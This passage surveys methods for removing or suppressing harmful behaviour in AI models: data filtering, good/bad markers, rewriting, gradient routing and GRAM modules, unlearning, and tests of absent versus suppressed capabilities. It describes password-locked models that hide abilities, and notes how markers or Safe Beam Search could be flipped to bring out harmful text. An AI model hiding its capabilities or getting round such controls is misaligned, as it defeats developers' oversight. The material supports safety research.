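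Liufu and colleagues tried this kind of cut with real robots. For folding a towel, they compared three ways of handling episodes in which the robot failed and then recovered, with ten trials for each:

| Treatment of the recovery episodes | Towels folded, undisturbed | Towels folded, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them whole | 0% | Not tested |
| Delete them | 40% | 20% |
| Cut off the part before the recovery | 40% | 20% |

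They argue that a policy trained on whole episodes can treat the mistake as the cue for the correction and so learn to make the mistake first. Deletion avoided this, and cutting had no advantage over deletion in this task.

Averaged over four tasks, policies trained on successes and trimmed recoveries succeeded in 42.5% of undisturbed trials and 37.5% of disturbed ones, compared with 25.0% and 20.0% for policies trained only on successes. With ten trials per task, a single trial changes a task's result by ten points, so these averages are more informative than the towel-folding results alone. Success at folding towels rose to 70%, both with and without disturbances, when the researchers used four times as much recovery data and labeled each part by how well it had gone.

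Filtering can remove too much data. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that folds boxes while a person steps in to correct it. In each new round of training, 80% of the data came from the previous round, 10% from the person's interventions and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. This mixture worked better than training on the interventions alone or on whole episodes. The robot may learn from its own actions around an intervention when not to change a good plan.

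Demonstrations can also be poor because they are inconsistent. *Physical AI* notes that even demonstrations that cover enough situations may contain errors, and different operators may work in different styles. The box-folding team collected ten extra hours of data under a stricter procedure and thought more would probably help. But collecting such data for every task would have cost too much, and recording corrections was a cheaper way to teach the fine adjustments.

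Finding the right place to cut an episode is harder than deciding which episodes to delete. Ge and colleagues had annotators mark where each recovery ended, which takes time for every recording. An automatic critic is faster, but the one Slinko and colleagues used missed most of the harmful steps.

Some recoveries aren't worth keeping. If a driver returns to the lane by swerving across oncoming traffic, a policy shouldn't learn from the recording, even if it's the only example of a return. The developer would do better to record a safer return or create one artificially.

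### Unsafe actions from safe demonstrations

A policy cloned only from safe trajectories can still act unsafely, even if nobody is trying to make it. Someone usually has to write a prompt to get a language model to produce a kind of letter that was deleted from its training data. But a robot can reach a situation missing from its data through its own small errors, or because somebody bumps into it.

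An unsafe action would often have been safe in another situation. Hu and colleagues describe a simulated robot, trained on complete demonstrations, whose arms kept applying excessive force until a part went into its socket. Pushing is harmless when the part is lined up with the socket but may break something when it isn't. Checking whether each recorded action was safe when it was demonstrated can't show whether the policy will repeat that action where it is unsafe.

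A policy can also combine safe actions into an unsafe one. If some drivers passed a tree on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages their steering can drive into the tree. A safety filter would not remove any of these recordings, because each one is safe.

The policy may also fail to take an action that safety requires. A filter that treats hard braking as a sign of danger would delete the drives in which hard braking prevented a crash, along with those in which the driver was careless. In the remaining drives, people brake gently, and a policy that copies them may brake too gently when a child runs into the road.

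Losing the recoveries is a problem for the argument that an imitator behaves no worse than its worst demonstrator. None of the 950 remaining drivers drives into a ditch, but a policy trained on their recordings might. Such a crash could kill someone, but it wouldn't refute Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction. Extinction would presumably take a long series of competent actions, and a car that can't find its way back to the road doesn't show that kind of competence.

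## Marking, rewriting or isolating harmful data instead of deleting it

Deleting a recording of bad driving or a toxic page also deletes anything useful in it. A developer can instead keep the data and mark it as harmful, rewrite it, or confine what the model learns from it to removable parameters. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that filtering alone can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe input, so fine control over safety is probably better than removing abilities. How much this improves safety depends on who has that control.

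### Good and bad markers

In conditional training, every stretch of text carries a label, and the model learns what text with each label looks like. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with small models of 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" marker before sentences that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. When the trained model generated text, they started it with the good marker.

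On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of the model's default text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers. The researchers also used markers to discourage personal information and badly formatted code. Deleting low-scoring documents was competitive with markers and beat them on code. But for code and personal information, deletion reduced the model's general ability more than any other method in the study. The comparison isn't quite even, because deletion applied to whole documents and markers to single sentences or lines.

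Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write adversarial prompts over ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best. Markers and filtering both made the models harder to provoke than ordinary training did, but the scores were still rising after the tenth round.

Harmful text that is marked stays in the training data, so the model can still write it. In the earlier worked example, deletion left about 0.05% of the data harmful. If the developer marks the flagged text instead of deleting it, the harmful share is the same 0.05% after good markers but about 32% after bad ones. Anyone who can switch the marker can make harmful text about 600 times more common with a single token. If each token of an ordinary prompt provides half a nat of evidence, as in the blackmailer example, the prompt would need about 14 tokens to do the same.

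A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good marker to every request and block the bad one, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's parameters.

### Searching for text that avoids the tag

Maini and colleagues insert a special tag at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict the tag when the surrounding text is unsafe, so the tag's probability works as a warning.

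Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this warning. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with its likeliest next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version adds a check at every step:

1. Extend each partial text with its likeliest next tokens.
2. For each extended text, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
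4. Keep the most probable texts from the other half.

Two partial texts with four possible tokens each give eight candidates. The search discards four and keeps the two most probable of the rest. It always discards half, however dangerous the candidates are, so if all eight lead to a threat, four of them still pass the check.

After harmless math fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with the full method, compared with 20% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons alone. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues likewise found that markers worked better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced in a later phase.

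Safe Beam Search changes which continuation is chosen, but the model can still produce the others. Someone who runs the model can use ordinary decoding, or reverse the check and keep the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

### Keeping the label out of the text

Even with a fixed marker, the model can have conflicting evidence about what comes next, for example when a "good" marker precedes half a blackmail letter. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the labels their own input. The paper labels each stretch of roughly 256 tokens with features that the text contains or lacks, drawn from a list of 844. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the part that writes text can read the result but can't change it.

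In one experiment, researchers used labels separate from the prompt to steer a 3-billion-parameter model toward 50 concepts, then let attackers add text to the prompt to make each concept disappear. When an automated search wrote the added text, the model kept 92% of its concept score. A similar-sized model trained on the same steered conversations, but given the concept in its prompt, kept 85%. Against soft prompts, which are optimized inputs that needn't correspond to real words, the model with separate labels kept 81% and the other kept less than half.

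The concepts came from a general steering benchmark, so these results don't show how well a label for harm would hold up. Attacks that wrote directly into the model's internals removed most of the steering. A label that prompts can't override would also work just as reliably for someone who has the model's parameters and sets the label to a harmful feature. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labeling a dataset the model reads only once would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

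### Labels for recorded actions

Developers can label trajectories in the same way. In return conditioning, the model trains on good and bad runs, each labeled with the total reward that followed, and the developer asks for a high reward when the model acts. Advantage conditioning labels shorter stretches by whether they went better than expected. The advantage of an action is

A = r + V(later) − V(now)

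where r is the reward collected in between and V is the estimated future reward.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and failure carries a much larger one. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is 50 steps from finishing. If it is 35 steps away after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 35 + 50 = 5. If it has fumbled and is still 45 steps away, the advantage is −5. The training input includes the words "Advantage: positive" when the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.

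The robot can then learn from failed attempts without imitating them by default. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots also collected new practice data and received human corrections, so the improvement isn't due to the labels alone. But Amin and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed a more conventional reinforcement learning method that used the same robot data.

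With labels like these, the developer in the driving example could keep all 50 drives whole. The drift out of the lane would get a negative label and the steering back a positive one, so nobody would have to decide where to cut. This works only if the reward accounts for danger. Amin and colleagues reward finishing the task quickly, so a driver who returned to the lane by swerving across oncoming traffic might get a positive label.

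The model can also still produce the clumsy actions, because it has learned what to do after the word "negative". *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, replaced the words with dedicated tokens in its version of the method. A developer could more easily keep such tokens out of a user's instructions, but someone who has the model could still use them.

### Rewriting harmful pages

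Rewriting replaces the original text in the training data with a safer version. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrite pages that scored from 1 to 3 on their harm scale, using 12 formats that included podcasts and classroom lectures. They instructed the model to give a warning before sensitive ideas, explain why the ideas were sensitive, and write sentences that would each be safe if read alone. The rewritten pages came to about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned some of those conversations into educational articles.

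It is hard to tell how much knowledge survives rewriting. Models trained with the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on raw web text in nine standard tests, including trivia and school subjects. But those tests cover general knowledge, and few of their questions are likely to depend on the rewritten pages.

Rewriting can remove facts, as the page about the lynching postcard shows. The original names the city, Duluth, gives the state and year, and says there were three victims. The excerpt Maini and colleagues print from the rewritten conversation omits these facts. It adds an explanation of racism and mentions people hanging from trees, which the original does not. A model trained on it would learn why lynching was wrong but not what happened in Duluth.

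Losing such details makes historical material less useful, but it is desirable for dangerous recipes. A model can learn the recipe from the rewritten chemist's letter if the quantities remain, however many warnings surround them. Rewriting the letter without the quantities protects about as well as deleting it, though the new text may still teach useful vocabulary, as the false biology papers apparently did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

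Rewriting data that demonstrates harmful tendencies probably improves a model's default behavior, but it doesn't much reduce the range of behavior the model can still produce. This is because a model trained on an explanation of why a letter is blackmail can sometimes work backward from the explanation to write such a letter.

### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing keeps the original text but controls which parameters it affects. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to make the example more probable. Normally, each example changes all the parameters. With gradient routing, harmful examples mainly change a chosen set of parameters, which the developer removes after training.

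Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few of the model's internal units for the harmful subject and treat each example according to its label:

| Label | Parameters the model uses on the example | Parameters the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
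| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without them from training on harmless examples.

The main advantage of this approach is that it can also isolate harmful text the classifier missed. Once labeled examples have made the reserved parameters good at a subject, unlabeled examples on the same subject tend to update those parameters too, an effect researchers call absorption. With filtering, the model learns from a missed document just as it would from any other.

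Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

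Spanish is an unusually easy case because its words look so different from English ones. The unlabeled text also came from the same kind of Spanish stories as the labeled text. Parameters that specialize in open threats may not absorb the polite threats that real filters tend to miss.

A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

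| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Masking therefore made relearning about as hard as filtering did. It also made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient, and its small advantage over the weak filter may be partly due to the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared the masked model with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

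### Modules that developers can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this idea to several subjects at once with a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. Ethan Roland, Murat Cubuktepe and Erick Martinez are equal first authors. Of the eleven authors, eight work at the company AE Studio, two work at Anthropic and one is independent.

GRAM gives every layer of the model a small module for each restricted subject. On a virology example, the model uses its shared core and the virology module. The example always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Ordinary text always updates the core. In a fifth of cases it also activates and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. To withhold virology from a user, the developer switches off the virology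 module.

The researchers trained 800-million-parameter GRAM models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module had about the same effect as training a separate model without that subject. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times the computing. A single GRAM model with four modules could in principle run with 16 different combinations of modules switched on or off.

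A simpler method, which trained a model on filtered data and then added a small set of parameters for each subject by LoRA fine-tuning, did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. But it did worse than GRAM when several subjects were switched on together, and when half the training data had no labels. In the half-labeled test, Roland and colleagues measured how far through ordinary training a model would match each method's loss on the restricted subjects, with a lower percentage meaning less knowledge. The figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for both filtering and the LoRA method. A figure near zero is unlikely, because much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English.

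GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, and its results stayed close to filtering's in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, each fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Roland and colleagues didn't test how instruction tuning would affect the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model.

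Isolation limits what the model can do only for people who don't have the removed parts, so a thief who copied the complete model would get all its capabilities. Shilov and colleagues also expect a model with a subject removed to use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, as filtered models do.

None of these experiments isolated a propensity. If a developer routed the blackmail letters into a module and switched it off, the rest of the model could still piece together how to blackmail from the other training text, as a model trained on filtered data could. If the developer also routed the novels and court judgments into the module, switching it off would remove much of what the model knows about people.

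### Comparison with deletion

The entries for isolation describe a model after the developer has removed or switched off the restricted parts.

| Method | Default behavior | Reachable behavior | Cost | Tolerance of labeling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Usually less harmful, but later safety training may work less well | Shrinks for rare facts, much less for propensities | Under 1% extra computing for O'Brien and colleagues' filter, plus lost data | Low: the model learns fully from missed text and loses text flagged by mistake |
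| Marking | Similar to deletion or better in small models | Doesn't shrink, and the label makes harmful behavior easier to call up | Cheap for a good or bad marker; about half of pretraining for Castillo and colleagues' detailed labels | Missed text counts as good, but text flagged by mistake stays available |
| Rewriting | Safer in Maini and colleagues' tests | Probably changes little for propensities; for facts, depends on which details survive | A language model has to rewrite every flagged page | Missed text stays as it was; text flagged by mistake loses some detail |
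| Isolation | Close to deletion for knowledge; untested for propensities | Close to deletion for knowledge, unless someone has the removed parts | 5% to 6% less efficient training with selective gradient masking; about one training run for all of GRAM's combinations | High in small tests, because the removable parts absorb much of the missed text |

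## How to tell an absent behavior from a suppressed one

One developer removes all the blackmail letters from a training set and trains a model on the rest. Another trains a model on the full set and then fine-tunes it to refuse. Neither model writes blackmail when asked, so you can't tell them apart just by asking. The behavior is probably *suppressed* in the refusing model, meaning the model can still do it but doesn't by default, whereas it may be *absent* from the filtered model, which would then have to learn it anew.

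### Absence as a cost

What fine-tuning can bring out of a model depends on the budget, so a useful definition of absence compares two costs:

a = C_restore / C_teach

C_restore is the least data or computing needed to bring the behavior up to a chosen level in the model under test. C_teach is the least needed to reach that level in a similar model that never had the behavior. The behavior is closer to absent as a approaches 1 and is suppressed when a is near 0. The comparison model needs the same general training as the model under test, because a blank network would also have to learn English.

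The ratio doesn't show the size of the costs. The largest filtered protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested was trained without viral proteins, yet restoring the lost performance cost less than $80.

Other definitions rely on prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hold that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the capability itself, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and erased otherwise. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the "erased" knowledge. This definition suits a model that customers can only prompt, but not one with published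 parameters, which anyone can fine-tune.

The strictest definition applies to single facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider a question whose answer Y nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it has learned. If θ stands for the model's parameters and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

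I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had started in 1949 instead, the final parameters should look no different. Nobody can check this directly for a real model, so researchers use indirect tests.

### Five tests

Here are five such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | If the behavior appears | If it doesn't appear |
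|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | The model shows it by default | It may be absent or suppressed |
| Examples or instructions in the prompt | The model had it, or the prompt supplied it | These prompts failed, but others might work |
| Probe of internal activity | The activity contains related information, which the model may not use | The parameters may still hold it in a form the probe can't read |
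| Harmless fine-tuning | It was suppressed, because the data couldn't have taught it | It is absent, or suppressed more firmly |
| Targeted fine-tuning | It was suppressed if this took far less than teaching a model that never had it | It is out of reach for this attack at this budget |

When a prompt includes examples, the results are hard to interpret because the examples demonstrate the behavior they are meant to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues' few-shot attack on a filtered chat model had this problem.

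A probe can mislead because researchers train it on labeled examples, so it can learn a connection that the model itself never uses. This may have happened when Wei and colleagues probed a filtered genome model for knowledge of viruses. A probe can also miss knowledge that a model has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, although the right prompts can still extract the knowledge.

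*Compared to What?* (2026) evaluated tests for hidden knowledge on models that knew the birth cities of invented people, models that had never learned them, and models built to hide them. Every behavioral test wrongly classified the hiding models as ignorant, while probes found the hidden facts. But after some standard unlearning methods, probes no longer found the facts, even though the models still relearned them quickly. The paper concludes that a developer shouldn't stop unlearning just because a probe's accuracy has fallen to chance. The models had at most 596 million parameters, and the relearning comparison used only one training run of a never-taught model.

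If fine-tuning on harmless text restores a behavior, that is strong evidence the behavior was only suppressed, as when training on Wikipedia text undid O'Brien and colleagues' circuit breaking. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the behavior is absent. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a model, and fifty steps of training on harmless text didn't bring it back. A single step of training on the secret itself did, and a probe could read the secret throughout. The paper reports no step count for a model that had never seen the secret, so some of that speed may only reflect how easy it is to teach a model one secret.

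### Reading a relearning curve

Targeted fine-tuning is most informative when the tester measures the score repeatedly during training and plots it against the number of fine-tuning steps, producing a relearning curve. Deeb and Roger warn that a recovery time means little without a baseline, because nobody knows in advance whether 100 steps is fast.

A good experiment therefore fine-tunes two control models on the same data. An unfiltered model shows what full recovery looks like. A model trained from scratch without the material shows what teaching it costs. In this invented example, testers ask four-option questions about the facts in the chemist's letters:

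| Fine-tuning steps | Unfiltered control | Never-taught control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 | 81% | 28% | 70% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 45% | 81% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 70% | 84% | 71% |

Models A and B both start at about the 25% expected from guessing, and after ten steps they still score about the same. After 100 steps, A has reached 70% and B only 29%. The never-taught control takes 5,000 steps to reach 70%, so a is 0.02 for model A, which had the facts all along, and almost 1 for model B. The unfiltered control also gains four points over the 5,000 steps, which suggests that a little of every model's improvement comes from practice at the test.

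The never-taught control is the hard one to make, because a developer working with real data would need a perfect filter. Researchers therefore prefer invented facts, or subjects that are easy to separate from the rest of the data, such as a foreign language.

### What later training leaves behind

Experiments of this kind mostly suggest that training after pretraining suppresses behavior without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. The researchers trained small models to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only one of those letters. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, cutting out 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the ability to count another letter.

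They also trained models to write short stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. Next they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control whose pretraining stories had contained none. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one of six fine-tuned versions:

| Training steps | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | Twists never in pretraining |
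|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Almost every percentage Jain and colleagues report for this test is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. Their loss curves are better evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On programming and math problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little information.

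A model that learned a skill before it was locked might be unusually easy to unlock, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning, which is supposed to remove knowledge, not just hide it. Fine-tuning a model on the forgotten facts might teach them again, so they divided the facts into five groups that gave no clues about one another. They made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on 628 facts from four of the groups, and tested it on 157 facts from the fifth. A model that had lost the facts should have improved very little on that group. In a check with invented birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them got at most 31% right after the same retraining.

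For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, then 88% of its score would be about 53%. The unlearned models would then have recovered about 80% of its margin above chance, which is still most of the supposedly deleted knowledge.

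By contrast, two of the three unlearning methods removed the invented birthdays fairly well. The models had learned these birthdays in a brief extra round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added this way is shallower. If so, testing unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning makes it look more effective than it is.

Newer experiments have measured the difference between relearning and learning. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never had it. To learn legal chess moves, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, so *a* is between 0.05 and 0.2. For a rule in the text notation that chemists use for molecules, they needed 4 to 11 times as many.

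Suppression can also turn into absence. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks fine-tuned to stop using some of the rules they had learned. The networks stopped quickly, and for a while they could relearn most of the rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer fine-tuning, this advantage was gone. For the simplest rules, relearning took longer than learning from scratch even early on (a is greater than 1), because the network first had to undo the suppression.

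### Making removal last

Behavior alone can't show that knowledge is gone, even when it almost perfectly matches that of a model that was never taught it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages were nearly identical to those of the English-only one. Then they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, and the bilingual model learned it much faster.

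A model with random starting parameters, trained to match the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The leftover Korean ability must therefore have been in the bilingual model's parameters, and training it to match those outputs didn't remove it.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a finished model, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used three methods to make models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and then distilled each into a student with random starting parameters. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Subliminal learning is usually weak when the two models have different starting parameters, as they do here, so it probably doesn't threaten this method.

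Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise and β sets the noise's strength. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 nothing of it remains. Distillation then repairs the damage using the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α makes relearning slower but means the repair requires more computing. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required.

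It worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Weapons-related biology and hacking became harder to relearn, but general knowledge scores fell by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Scores that mislead

A relearning curve is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. On O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer on 405 questions, almost a third of the test.

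The filtered models scored about 40% on the full set, about 34% without the 405 guessable questions, and at chance on the fill-in version. A tester with only the original questions would have thought that a good deal of knowledge had survived and that the filter worked much worse than it did.

The opposite error is also possible. A filter might remove so many exam-style documents that a model does badly because it doesn't know how to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the biology test, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap of nearly ten points that remained between them.

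An attack can also raise a score without restoring any knowledge. When the researchers altered the filtered models' internal activity to favor correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but fill-in scores didn't. The researchers suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack.

### Why failure proves little

The best elicitation result so far is a lower bound on what a model can be brought to do. A failed attempt shows only that the method and budget used in that attempt weren't enough.

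Greenblatt and colleagues knew the password, so they could measure how much of the hidden ability each attempt failed to recover. In one test they had no good demonstrations and only rewarded correct answers. This worked for programming when the locked model already solved some problems. In math, the weak model it imitated was so bad that there were few correct answers to reward, and much of the ability stayed hidden. Demonstrations from a mediocre model also left a large gap on some tasks, no matter how many the researchers used. In both cases, an auditor without the password would have underestimated what the model could do.

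The same problem affects the ratio between C_restore and C_teach. The most efficient known way to restore a behavior gives an upper bound on C_restore, since somebody may find a more efficient one. Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. C_teach is an upper bound too, so the ratio is fair only if the tester searches equally hard for both models. Lee and colleagues, for example, tried several learning rates on every model and used the fastest recovery for each.

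Even a thorough search can miss a suppressed behavior. Deeb and Roger note that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others, even though the model still contained them all.

### Testing for a propensity

Testers can check a model's factual answers against a key, and they can divide facts into groups so that learning one group doesn't reveal the others. They can't do either with a propensity such as cruelty. A few cruel letters demonstrate cruelty in general, so testers can't train the model on some examples and hold back others as an independent test. If a filtered model writes cruel letters after training on ten of them, we can't tell whether the training uncovered the behavior or taught it.

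Prompts have the same weakness. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether chatbots refrain from giving unsolicited advice. GPT-5's average restraint score rose from 5.91 to 9.32 with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to give no advice unless asked. The paper concludes that the restraint was suppressed by default, because one instruction couldn't restore a lost ability.

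That is probably right about GPT-5, which must have read many examples of tactful listening. But the argument wouldn't work for a model trained on filtered data. An instruction with a one-sentence description of restraint may be all a competent writer needs to show it for the first time. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, that instruction is like the French dictionary.

The token ratio is less useful here too. In the experiment that compared lost skills with ones never learned, having once had the skill gave nearly no advantage for subject–verb agreement, as in "the dogs bark". Models that had never trained on it needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as models that had lost it, perhaps because models can learn most of the rule from the rest of English.

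Blackmail may be similar. Suppose the refusing model needs ten blackmail letters to start writing competent threats, and the filtered model needs twelve, the same as any model that had never seen such a letter. The ratio would be 0.83 for the refusing model and 1 for the filtered one. Blackmail would count as mostly absent from the refusing model and entirely absent from the filtered one, even though anyone could restore it to both in an afternoon.
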